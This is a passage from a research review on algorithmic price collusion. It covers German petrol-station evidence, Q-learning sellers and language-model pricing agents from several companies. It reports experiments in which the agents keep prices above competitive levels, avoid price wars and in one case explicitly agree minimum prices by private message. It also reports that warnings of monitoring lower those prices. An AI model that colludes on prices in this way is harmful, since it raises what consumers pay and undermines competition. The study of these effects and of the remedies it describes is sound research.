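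People and programs also used different strategies to cooperate. In the versions that favoured cooperation most, 83 to 95 percent of the strategies that Kasberger and colleagues estimated for people were either tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, or grim trigger, which defects permanently after any defection. Programs that kept the same partner throughout training hardly ever learned grim trigger. When the researchers instead rotated partners within larger groups, as they had done with people, grim trigger became the programs' main cooperative strategy, and the odd strategy of cooperating only after mutual defection disappeared. How a program retaliates therefore depends on both its training partners and its learning rule.

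In practice, people decide whether to use a pricing program. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let participants hand their pricing to a collusive self-learning program or receive its advice. Both options led to lower prices than when people set prices without a program. A program that colludes with its training partner can therefore make a market more competitive when people choose when to follow it.

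### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The firms did not disclose which stations used it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for abrupt changes in each station's pricing that are typical of software. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread. A station may adopt software because its local market is already changing, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station.

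Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with a local rival. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station had adopted it. In an early version of their study, from 2020, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose 28 percent when both stations in a pair adopted the software, and found no change when only one did. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without rivals. The pattern resembles Werner's result for two-seller markets, where one program did not change the price but two raised it.

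The resemblance does not show that the stations' programs learned to punish price cuts as Calvano and colleagues' did. Nobody outside the firms could inspect the software or force a station to cut its price for a day. Werner describes petrol-pricing programs of this kind as neural networks that learn from existing data, not by trial and error in the market. The margins also don't show whether rival stations had separately trained programs. The stations may have bought from the same supplier, and Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) discusses how a supplier could become the hub through which its customers collude. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, thought that such shared systems might already justify new legislation. Dorner thought it was too early to rewrite antitrust law for independent programs that learn to collude, because the simulations avoid many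 of the problems that learning programs face in real markets.

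## Language-model sellers drawn from one model family

Firms can use a language model to set prices without training it in their market, because it has already learned a good deal about business from its training text. Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices, while language models have reached them in fewer than 300. In most of the experiments so far, the sellers were copies of one model, so they shared all their training but had not learned by playing against each other.

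### GPT-4 and two wordings of the same goal

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' market, where the two sellers' goods differ somewhat. The Nash price in this market is 1.47, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 1.92. They ran the main experiment in the winter of 2023–24, when GPT-4 was the only one of the five models they tried that reliably found the most profitable price for a seller with no rivals.

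In each of 300 rounds, an agent received a prompt with its goal, its unit cost, a price ceiling and up to 100 rounds of history. The history covered both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. The prompt did not include the demand formula or mention that the rival was a computer program. Because GPT-4 retains nothing between calls, each agent also wrote two short files, one of plans and one of insights, which were added to its next prompt. When Fish and colleagues erased both files after every round, only 6 of 12 agents found the best price, compared with all 12 of those that kept their files. The agents in this test had no rival, so the result doesn't show whether the files help two sellers coordinate.

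Every prompt made long-run profit the top priority. In 21 runs, the prompt also warned the agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability" (the profit wording). In another 21, the prompt instead encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the rival usually sells more (the undercutting wording).

Prices ended above the Nash level with both wordings. With the undercutting wording, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the collusion index calculated from profits was about 0.55. With the profit wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above the joint-profit price, and total profits came close to the maximum. The undercutting wording did not tell agents anything the others didn't know, since all agents with either wording answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether pricing below a rival usually sells more.

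When the two sellers had different wordings, both still charged more than the Nash price. The seller with the profit wording charged more than its rival and earned less.

### How much fear of price wars explains

The agents' plans suggest that prices were high partly because the agents were avoiding price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of these 221 came from agents with the profit wording.

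To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the gap between the Nash and joint-profit prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The insights were erased in both tests, so their removal can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The plans therefore influence prices, but the effect is small compared with how far prices rose above Nash.

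There is less evidence that the agents retaliated strongly enough to deter price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both sellers' previous prices. With the profit wording, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. If the rival's cut were permanent, the agent's response would eventually grow to about 2 cents. With responses that weak, a seller that permanently dropped its price from the joint-profit level of 1.92 to 1.66 would still earn about 16 percent more than before. The agents may respond more strongly to large cuts than to the ordinary price changes used in this estimate. Forcing one agent to make a large cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning programs, would test this.

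In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with another company's model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit wording again led to higher prices, but only about 5 percent of runs with that wording ended above the joint-profit price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the Nash price. Wording therefore affected prices in both companies' models, although the price levels differed.

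DeepSeek-V3.1 also seemed to match its rival's price cuts much more fully than GPT-4 did. Garra estimates that the rival would eventually match about 95 percent of a permanent price cut, whichever wording it had. Two prices that moved together for some other reason would produce the same estimate. But if the responses are real, these sellers retaliated more than GPT-4 and still charged less, so stronger retaliation doesn't necessarily mean higher prices.

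In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-wording test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model released two years after the original experiment. The average price was 1.79, but the average profit gives a collusion index of only 0.43. If both sellers in every run had charged 1.79, the index would have been about 0.89, so many sellers must have charged well above or below that average. Their follow-up work also found high prices, to varying degrees, with Claude and Gemini models. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that agents with the same design as the GPT-4 ones also keep prices high when the goods are identical and the cheapest seller takes the whole market. The results depend on how a firm deploys the model as well as on the model and the prompt.

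### Changing one condition at a time

Real competitors will rarely use identical agents with identical instructions. Keppo and colleagues therefore started with two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in the same market and changed one condition at a time. They ran each version ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping a run early if all prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

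The prompt set each seller's patience by giving a discount factor and an instruction to maximise discounted profit. Patient sellers had a discount factor of 0.95, and myopic sellers had a factor of 0, so only the current round counted for them. Pairs of myopic sellers settled almost exactly at the Nash price, although their prompts did not include the demand formula. They evidently understood the instruction and could find a good price by experimenting.

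The table shows the results for two sellers. The last column is approximate because it assumes that both sellers charged the average price. It is blank for pairs with a Q-learning program, whose prices did not settle. For those pairs, the table shows the lower of the two prices in the last round, averaged over the runs.

| Sellers | Rounds to settle | Price | Above Nash | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
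| Two patient | 195 | 1.801 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Large and small model, both patient | 458 | 1.775 | 21% | 0.87 |
| Patient and myopic | 141 | 1.619 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Unequal data access, both patient | 151 | 1.576 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Patient model and adaptive Q-learner | Never | 1.583 | 8% | – |
| Patient model and frozen Q-learner | Never | 1.506 | 2% | – |
| Two myopic | 159 | 1.472 | 0% | 0.00 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that a difference in patience itself disrupts coordination. But the price was 1.47 with two myopic sellers, 1.80 with two patient sellers, and 1.62 with one of each, which is close to the midpoint. Replacing a patient seller with a myopic one may therefore lower the price by about the same amount whether the other seller is patient or myopic.

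The mixed pair's price may not be a sign of collusion either, even though it is above the Nash price that standard theory predicts for a pair with one myopic seller. Prices in this market are strategic complements, so even a myopic seller will follow a higher price part of the way. In one run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. Even if the myopic seller had charged 1.55, its best one-round reply to 1.65, the patient seller would have earned 6 percent more than at Nash, so it can gain from a high price without any threat of retaliation.

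Fish and colleagues had also tried to make GPT-4 agents less patient by adding a statement to the undercutting wording that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. This doesn't contradict the result with DeepSeek-R1, because a discount factor of 0 is a far stronger instruction than a preference for earlier profit, which even a very patient seller with a discount factor of 0.99 has.

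**Data access.** In this version, one seller saw both sellers' past prices, while the other saw only its own results. Suppose a seller notices its rival's price cut with probability ρ, and both sellers return to Nash play forever once it does. The rival will then hold back only if its discount factor satisfies

δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πC + ρ(πC − πN)).

With ρ = 1 this is the standard condition from the first section, and as ρ falls towards 0 the threshold rises towards 1. The informed seller therefore has more reason to undercut, since its rival may not notice. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the informed seller did undercut. It tested higher prices before settling at 1.55, while the uninformed seller stayed at 1.60. The study didn't include a version in which neither seller saw the other's prices, so the cause could be either the unequal information or simply the uninformed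 seller's lack of data.

Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one slowed coordination but barely lowered the price. Based on the prices and written reasoning from one run, Keppo and colleagues suggest that the larger model led and the smaller one followed. In the first 344 rounds of that run, the larger model changed its price 48 times and the smaller one 83 times. The larger model's price ended near 1.75 and the smaller one's near 1.80. At those prices, the larger model earns about 15 percent more than the smaller one, which still earns about a third more than it would at the Nash equilibrium.

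A simpler explanation is that model size did not affect the sellers' incentives. Both had the same costs, customers, patience and information, so matching prices still split the gains roughly equally. Human sellers with unequal costs have no such obvious way to split the gains. The two models were also closely related, because DeepSeek had trained both to reproduce the reasoning of its larger R1 model. They count as separately trained, but such models can differ more than these two do.

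The Q-learning programs first trained against each other, then faced the language model either with their strategies frozen or while still learning. Prices did not settle in either case. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to the difference in algorithms, because a Q-learner cannot interpret a steady high price as an invitation to cooperate. But Eschenbaum and colleagues found that frozen Q-learners also fall back to about Nash profits when they meet Q-learners from other training runs. Prices could equally have failed to settle because the Q-learners had adapted their strategies to their original training partners.

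The Q-learners may also have explored too little to learn to coordinate, even with each other. As Keppo and colleagues describe it, exploration faded a thousand times faster than in Calvano and colleagues' main setting. The adaptive version had at most 1,000 rounds to adjust to the language model, which is very little for Q-learning.

### When a higher price earns less

As a robustness test, Keppo and colleagues ran several of these pairs five times each with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025. They report the same pattern, with two patient sellers again charging the most. But converting the prices into profits, again assuming both sellers charged the average price, reverses the pattern.

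| GPT-5-mini sellers | Price | Relative to Nash | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 2.312 | +57% | 0.14 |
| Patient and myopic | 1.999 | +36% | 0.96 |
| Unequal data access | 2.087 | +42% | 0.83 |
| Two myopic | 1.046 | −29% | −1.7 |

The two patient sellers charged so much more than the joint-profit price of 1.92 that they earned only slightly more than they would have at the Nash equilibrium. Either could have more than doubled its profit for a round by dropping its price to about 1.76. The less patient and less informed pairs earned more because their prices were closer to the joint-profit level. The patient pair was still the worst for consumers, so the original conclusion holds if the concern is high prices, but not if the question is how well the sellers coordinated for their own benefit.

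The myopic pair did not maximise current profit either. A seller whose rival charged 1.05 could more than triple its profit by charging about 1.33. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated patience as a cue to price high or low, while the DeepSeek sellers' prices fit the economic calculation better. Evaluators who change a model's stated horizon should therefore check that a single myopic seller, or a pair of them, behaves as intended.

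### Why three sellers charged more than two

When a third seller joined two patient DeepSeek sellers, the price rose from 1.80 to 2.00, and it fell only when there were four or five sellers. Human price-setters, by contrast, coordinate less when a third seller joins.

Keppo and colleagues measured every price against the two-seller Nash price of 1.47, which makes the percentages hard to compare across market sizes. As sellers are added, the Nash price falls because each seller loses more customers when it raises its price, while the joint-profit price rises because a wider choice of products leaves fewer customers who prefer to buy nothing. The next table gives both benchmarks for each market size, calculated from their demand formula.

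| Sellers | Nash price | Joint-profit price | Observed price | Above 1.47, as reported | Above own Nash price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

The corrected figures show more coordination in the larger markets. Four sellers raised the price by about the same percentage as two did, but captured less of the available gain. With five sellers, prices never settled but were still well above the Nash price for a five-seller market. The five-seller figures are probably too low, because they use the lowest of the five prices in the last round.

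With the corrected benchmarks, three sellers still did slightly better than two, with an index of 1.00 compared with 0.91. Part of the rise in price is what successful collusion would produce anyway, because the joint-profit price is higher with three sellers. The rest may be luck, because that price is exactly 2.00, a round number that would be an obvious focal point even for sellers who didn't know how to maximise profit. The joint-profit price for two sellers was 1.92, which is not a round number. Fish and colleagues multiplied all costs and prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs. Multiplying by 3.2 would make the joint-profit price for three sellers 6.40, which would help to separate coordination from a preference for round numbers.

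Sellers that are copies of one model may also face less uncertainty about whether the others will cooperate. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's account of human groups, each extra player adds a separate risk that somebody will not cooperate. If every seller is the same model with the same prompt, those risks are not separate, because if one copy is willing to start with a high price, the others probably are too. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies two sellers that rely on the same pre-trained model, whose internal bias influences its prices.

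Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives direct evidence that copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In a software project it describes, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. But similarity does not always help cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

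Keppo and colleagues point to strategic uncertainty to explain why four and five DeepSeek sellers did worse, since the larger groups' written reasoning was more cautious and defensive. Learning may also have been harder, because each additional seller's price experiments make it harder for the others to tell how their own prices affect their profits. Similarity does not explain the worse results, and neither does impatience. Threats of Nash play can sustain the joint-profit price at discount factors of about 0.39, 0.49, 0.56 and 0.62 with two, three, four and five sellers, all far below the 0.95 in the prompts.

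Anthropic found coordination in larger groups. In experiments published in August 2026, three to eight agents set prices for goods with the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. In one version, the agents could message each other privately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In another, they could not communicate directly, but they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

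The first version is explicit collusion. The second could be tacit coordination, and Anthropic describes it as collusion, but competing sellers with the same costs would also set matching prices at the Nash equilibrium. Anthropic does not report how high the prices were or whether the agents retaliated against price cuts.

### Instructions, fines and a new competitor

Firms might use a language model to write their pricing prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model read the market records of pairs of GPT-5.2 sellers and revise their instructions. After three revisions, the sellers' prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level, including in markets not used for the revisions. Total profit did not change significantly.

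The revised instructions included keeping a steady discount relative to the rival and avoiding identical prices. Both sellers used the same instructions, which a model revised using both sellers' records to raise their combined profit. Tian prohibited specific prices and hidden messages in the instructions, but the process was still a form of joint training. Two firms that optimised their prompts separately might get a different result.

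Instructions can also push prices down. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Normal competition in this market would lead to a price of 1.47, so the lower price is not evidence that the sellers had learned to compete normally.

Garra compared three remedies with DeepSeek-V3.1, using seven runs for each wording and remedy. With the profit wording and no intervention, the average price was 1.73. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 1.58. Fines that grew with the size and duration of overcharging lowered it to 1.51, close to Nash. The sellers saw only their profit after the fine, and their plans contained no clear sign that they had detected the penalty. Because the fines acted through profits, they did not depend on the model following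 an instruction, but a real regulator would need a good estimate of the Nash price to set them.

The largest drop came from adding a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47. The two language-model sellers then charged 1.33 on average, below the new Nash price of about 1.38. In the DeepSeek-R1 experiment, a third copy of the same model joined the other two in charging a higher price. The models and prompts differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a new competitor may lower prices more if it does not respond to the others' prices than if it is another copy of the same model.

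## Language-model sellers given different views of the market

Fish and colleagues showed each GPT-4 seller every recent price its rival had charged. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were lower when one seller couldn't see its rival's recent prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* reports what happens when all the sellers get more or less of this information, in different formats. Many of its experiments use a market in which high prices are unusually hard to sustain.

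### A winner-takes-all market

In this market, 1,000 buyers all go to the cheapest seller and will pay up to 0.36 each. A unit costs 0.10 to make, and prices go from cost to 0.36 in 20 steps of 0.013. Sellers that tie for the lowest price split the buyers. If two sellers both charge k steps above cost, each earns 6.5k, but a seller that undercuts the other by one step earns 13(k − 1). Undercutting is more profitable when k is greater than 2, so the only prices two sellers can share at a Nash equilibrium are 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126. At 0.36, the joint-profit price, each seller earns 130, and either could earn 247 by dropping its price one step.

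The researchers first tried seven standard learning rules in all 28 possible pairings, with ten runs of 10 million rounds each. In 25 pairings, the price ended within the Nash range. Two rules that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned reached that range within 10,000 rounds. Pairs that did not make this calculation took a median of about 640,000 rounds.

In theory, some learning rules can do better than this. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on which mistakes a rule learns to avoid. Suppose that costs are zero, a buyer pays up to 100, and two sellers always charge the same price as each other, drawn at random so that it is at least x with probability 37/x for any x between 37 and 100. Each earns about 37 on average, and no fixed price would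 have earned more, so a rule that compares its results only with fixed prices has nothing to correct. But either seller could have nearly doubled its profit by charging 79 whenever it charged 80, 69 whenever it charged 70, and so on. Maiti and colleagues prove that if both sellers' rules learn to make such replacements, neither seller's average profit can exceed the margin of a single price step.

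Many common rules end up competing even though they don't check for such replacements. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) proves that rules settle at the Nash price or right next to it if they seldom choose a price whose average profit has been clearly lower than another's.

The clearest exception is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which picks the price with the highest average profit so far, after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. On a price index that runs from 0 at cost to 1 at the ceiling, two UCB sellers reached 0.93, while the highest Nash price scores 0.10. Bichler and colleagues also found high prices when UCB played itself, but results varied widely between runs. Prices were close to Nash when UCB met a different rule, and UCB sellers raised prices much less when there were more than three of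 them. *Algorithmic Collusion And The Minimum Price Markov Game* (2024) found that UCB also tended to cooperate in a market where the lowest price wins.

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) explain in *The Illusion of Collusion* why two identical copies of UCB settle on a high price. UCB makes no random choices, so copies that earn the same profits keep choosing the same price, and neither gets data on what it would earn by cutting its price alone. Each compares only the profit when both prices are high with the profit when both are low, and so chooses the high price. They prove that two identical rules without randomness always reach this outcome in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that it never lasts when both rules keep making random choices. Similarity alone can therefore produce high prices between two copies of a program, even if neither has any information that a rival exists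 and neither threatens the other.

### One model, two set-ups

Most of the language-model sellers in *How language model agents reshape price competition* were copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In the raw-history set-up, which closely follows Fish and colleagues' design, the model chooses one price each round. It reads a list of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and its prompt uses the profit wording.

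In the summary set-up, the model decides only every 25 rounds. It reads a table of its own results over the last 75 rounds, with one row per price showing average sales, average profit and the recent trend. It does not see the rival's prices. It then assigns a probability to each of the 21 possible prices, and a program uses these probabilities to draw a price in each of the next 25 rounds. The prompt uses neutral wording. In a variant, the prompt uses the profit wording and the model decides every 50 rounds.

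The table shows the results when two copies with the same set-up competed. The market price is the lower of the two prices, averaged over the last part of each run.

| Set-up | Runs | Rounds per run | Market price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 5 | 300 | 0.322 | 0.85 |
| Summary, every 25 rounds | 10 | 2,000 | 0.113 | 0.05 |
| Summary, every 50 rounds, profit wording | 10 | 2,000 | 0.113 | 0.05 |

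The same model kept prices near the monopoly level in one set-up and let them fall almost to cost in the other. The prompt wording cannot explain the difference, because the variants with profit wording and neutral wording ended at the same low price.

The raw-history sellers did have an obvious focal point, because their prompt gave a ceiling on what any customer would pay, and in this market that ceiling is the joint-profit price. Sellers in Fish and colleagues' market had to discover a joint-profit price well below the ceiling.

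### A simple rule that imitates the summary sellers

To find out what the summary sellers were doing, the researchers built a small program that imitates them, which they call downward-biased belief search. It gives each price a score:

score = recent profit − penalty for failing to sell − 0.096 × steps above the current price.

Profit here is a share of the monopoly profit, and the "current price" is the one the seller charged most often since its last decision. When the researchers fitted the program to the model's decisions, the penalty for failing to sell was close to zero. The last term mostly determines the program's choice, because selling to everyone at a price one step higher adds only 0.05 to the profit part of the score, less than the 0.096 penalty for moving up a step.

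The program turns the scores into probabilities and gives extra weight to the four prices just above the current one. It then blends the result with the seller's recent prices, which get a little over half the weight.

When two sellers follow this rule, their prices drift downwards. If both usually charge 0.20 and one happens to draw a slightly lower price, that seller gets all the buyers. Both then learn that lower prices have been doing better. The rule cannot represent the possibility that a price cut by one seller will provoke a cut by the other.

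The researchers replaced the model with the program in 70 runs not used for fitting. The program's average price near the end differed from the model's by 0.020, or about one and a half price steps, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the other rules they tried. This is good evidence that the summary sellers' low prices do not require reasoning about a rival. The evidence is slightly weaker because the researchers added the weight on recent prices after an earlier version of the program undercut too often. The program does not describe the raw-history sellers.

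Raw-history sellers mentioned something about the rival, such as its likely response or the danger of a price war, in 94 percent of their written plans, compared with 34 percent for summary sellers making decisions every 25 rounds.

### Which differences matter

The two set-ups differ in output format, history format, update interval and whether the seller sees its rival's prices. To separate the effects of these features, the researchers started from the raw-history set-up and changed one or more of them, with five runs for each version. They used Calvano and colleagues' differentiated market, where the price index is 0 at the Nash price of 1.47 and 1 at the joint-profit price of 1.92.

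| Output | History | Rival's prices | Rounds per decision | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single price | Raw | Visible | 1 | 0.97 |
| One of 21 prices | Raw | Visible | 1 | 1.09 |
| Distribution | Raw | Visible | 1 | 1.07 |
| Any single price | Raw | Hidden | 1 | 0.56 |
| Any single price | Summary | Visible | 1 | 0.53 |
| Any single price | Summary | Hidden | 1 | 0.31 |
| Distribution | Summary | Hidden | 1 | 0.24 |
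| Distribution | Raw | Visible | 50 | 1.04 |
| Distribution | Summary | Hidden | 50 | 0.14 |

Asking the sellers for a distribution of prices instead of a single price did not lower prices. The index rose slightly above 1, but the sellers earned no more because their prices had passed the most profitable level.

**History format.** Replacing the raw history with a summary cut the index to 0.53, and all five runs fell below the range of the original set-up. Sellers that saw only the last five rounds in raw form still scored 1.13, so the amount of history does not explain the drop. The summary removes the order of events, so a seller can no longer see who moved first. It also calculates the average profit at each price, which points the seller towards the prices that have earned the most. The experiment does not show which of these two changes lowers prices.

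Hiding the rival's prices lowered the average index about as much as summarising the history did, but the evidence is weaker because individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. Doing both brought the index to 0.31, roughly as expected if each change independently nearly halved it.

The researchers never changed the update interval alone. Sellers that made a decision every 50 rounds also saw 250 rounds of history instead of 100. With raw histories and visible prices, the combined change made almost no difference. With summaries and hidden prices, the index fell from 0.24 to 0.14, but each seller made only two decisions in the 100 rounds used for scoring, so this small drop may not mean much.

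These comparisons explain the contrast in the winner-takes-all market only by analogy. The researchers ran only one of the altered versions in that market, the raw-history set-up, which scored 0.88. The information a seller receives probably matters in both markets, but the experiments do not show how much of the gap between 0.85 and 0.05 comes from each change.

### The comparison with people

In Huck and colleagues' experiments, people selling in quantity markets competed harder when they saw each rival's action and profit, while price markets showed no significant difference. The language models charged more when they saw their rival's prices, which at first sight is the opposite of how people responded in the quantity markets.

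However, people in the human treatment also saw their rivals' profits, which gave them someone to copy, while the models never saw their rival's. The models' response agrees in direction with Stigler's argument about secret price cuts and with Fiala and Suetens's uncertain estimate that seeing actions alone makes people compete slightly less. The comparison is still loose, because Huck and colleagues' less-informed sellers saw the average action of three rivals, while the less-informed models saw nothing about their single rival.

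The standard learning rules used the same information to calculate what each price would have earned against the rival's last price, so they reached the Nash range sooner. The raw-history models often wrote in their plans that undercutting might lead the rival to lower its future prices, and sometimes rejected a profitable price cut for that reason.

### When different sellers meet

The raw-history sellers' high prices depended on which rival they faced. In the differentiated market, their price index was 1.11 against a copy of themselves, about 0.20 against UCB and 0.04 against a rule that used the rival's price to evaluate every alternative. Each pairing had only two to five runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between facing a copy and facing a standard rule is large.

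In the winner-takes-all market, summary sellers earned 71 to 72 percent of all profits over 2,000 rounds against each of four slower, standard rules. They did so without raising prices, mostly by undercutting their competitors. A firm could therefore have good reason to adopt a language model even if it led to lower prices.

The researchers also paired a raw-history seller with one that used summaries and distributions but updated every round. When both saw their rival's prices, prices reached the top of the range after about 45 rounds. In the last 100 rounds, the raw-history seller always charged 0.36. The other seller charged the same in two-thirds of those rounds and one step less in the rest, which gave it 66 percent of the profits.

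The raw-history seller did not punish these cuts. It was still earning about 87 per round, compared with 13 at the highest Nash price, so tolerating them was more profitable than a price war. But the seller held its price without retaliating against repeated undercutting, and retaliation is what would identify tacit coordination. The experiments did not force a price cut to test whether the seller would have responded to a more aggressive rival.

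When the researchers hid the raw-history seller's prices from its rival, the rival still learned from its own sales that high prices were safe. The rival undercut the raw-history seller in about three-quarters of the last 100 rounds and earned 71 percent of the profits. The raw-history seller sometimes cut its price briefly to win back buyers, then raised it again. The researchers call this pattern anchor-and-harvest. The market price averaged 0.26, which was lower than with visible prices but far above the Nash level. Hiding prices therefore does not reliably restore competition when another seller keeps its price high.

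Each of these mixed markets, and each market with more sellers, ran only once, for 300 rounds. A market of three raw-history sellers ended with an average market price of 0.26. A market of four settled at the ceiling of 0.36, where any seller could have nearly quadrupled its profit for a round by undercutting the others. Three-seller markets that combined the two kinds of seller ended at or near the Nash range.

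Which seller benefits from a high price can also depend on the model. When a raw-history Gemini seller faced one that chose single prices from a summary, and both saw their rival's prices, the summary seller earned 86 percent of the profits. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in both roles, the sellers split the profits equally at the ceiling with reasoning off, but the raw-history seller earned 96 percent with reasoning set to medium.

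## Models from four companies in one market

Competing firms may well buy pricing tools built on different companies' models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this by putting models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek into one market in various combinations. The models came from separate training runs and could not exchange messages. Some combinations kept profits close to the joint maximum, but the market with one model from each company ended near the Nash benchmark on average.

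### The temptation to undercut

Lee used Calvano and colleagues' market, but with four sellers instead of two. The Nash price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05. Each seller earns 0.082 per round at the Nash price and 0.201 at the joint-profit price. If three sellers charge 2.05, the fourth can earn 0.355 in a single round by charging about 1.61. Threats of Nash play can therefore sustain the joint maximum if the discount factor is at least

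(0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.082) ≈ 0.56.

A seller that undercuts gains 0.154 once, then loses 0.12 in every later round, so two rounds of punishment are enough to cancel the gain. The markets ran for 200 rounds, but the sellers were told only that the game would last an unknown number of rounds.

The models were each company's cheapest in September 2026: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee switched their reasoning off or set it to the lowest level. The prompt, a shortened version of one by Fish and colleagues, told each seller to maximise long-run profit and gave its cost, the permitted prices (0 to 5) and the number of sellers. It did not give the demand formula or mention undercutting or coordination. In each round, a seller saw all four prices and its own sales and profit for the last 20 rounds, but not its rivals' profits. It also saw the plan and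 the insight it had written in the previous round, each up to 40 words.

Lee tested 11 combinations: four markets with a single model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times and measured the results over the last 50 rounds.

### Each model against copies of itself

The table shows the averages for the single-model markets and how many of the 20 runs ended in each outcome. Lee counted a run as near the joint maximum if its collusion index was at least 0.6, and as overpriced if its average price was more than 0.30 above the joint-profit price.

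| Sellers | Collusion index | Price | Near joint maximum | Partly collusive | Near Nash | Overpriced | Below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 |

Four Claude sellers always stayed above the Nash benchmark without talking, which four human sellers seldom do. They usually settled on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 15 rounds. The DeepSeek average combines two outcomes. Half the runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half ended between 1.6 and 2.2.

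GPT's index is negative because its sellers usually charged so much that few customers bought anything, not because they competed. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20. About 98 percent of potential customers buy something when all four sellers charge the Nash price, 76 percent at the joint-profit price, and only 7 percent at 3.00. At 3.00, each seller earns 0.034, less than half its Nash profit, and the index is −0.40. Buyers in the GPT markets were worse off on average than they would have been under a monopoly.

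The GPT sellers' written plans contained only rules for staying close to their rivals' prices, with no profit calculations. The market therefore followed whichever seller had moved last, and prices did not settle in any of the 20 runs.

Some Gemini markets also ended at prices so high that the sellers would have earned more by charging less. Lee writes that four runs stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller charged in the first round. But at least one of the four must have ended at a lower price, because otherwise the other 16 runs would have needed profits above the joint maximum to produce the reported average profit. Lee also reports that 18 of the 20 Gemini runs earned well above Nash profit, which suggests that only two stayed at 3.00.

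Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. The four models differ enough to support that conclusion for this prompt and market, but the Gemini results in the previous section suggest that the tendency also depends on the information a model receives.

### Mixing the models

The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the same models' own markets. The last column shows how many of the 20 runs settled, meaning that prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

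| Sellers | Collusion index | Average index in own markets | Price | Average price in own markets | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 | 3 |
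| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 5 |

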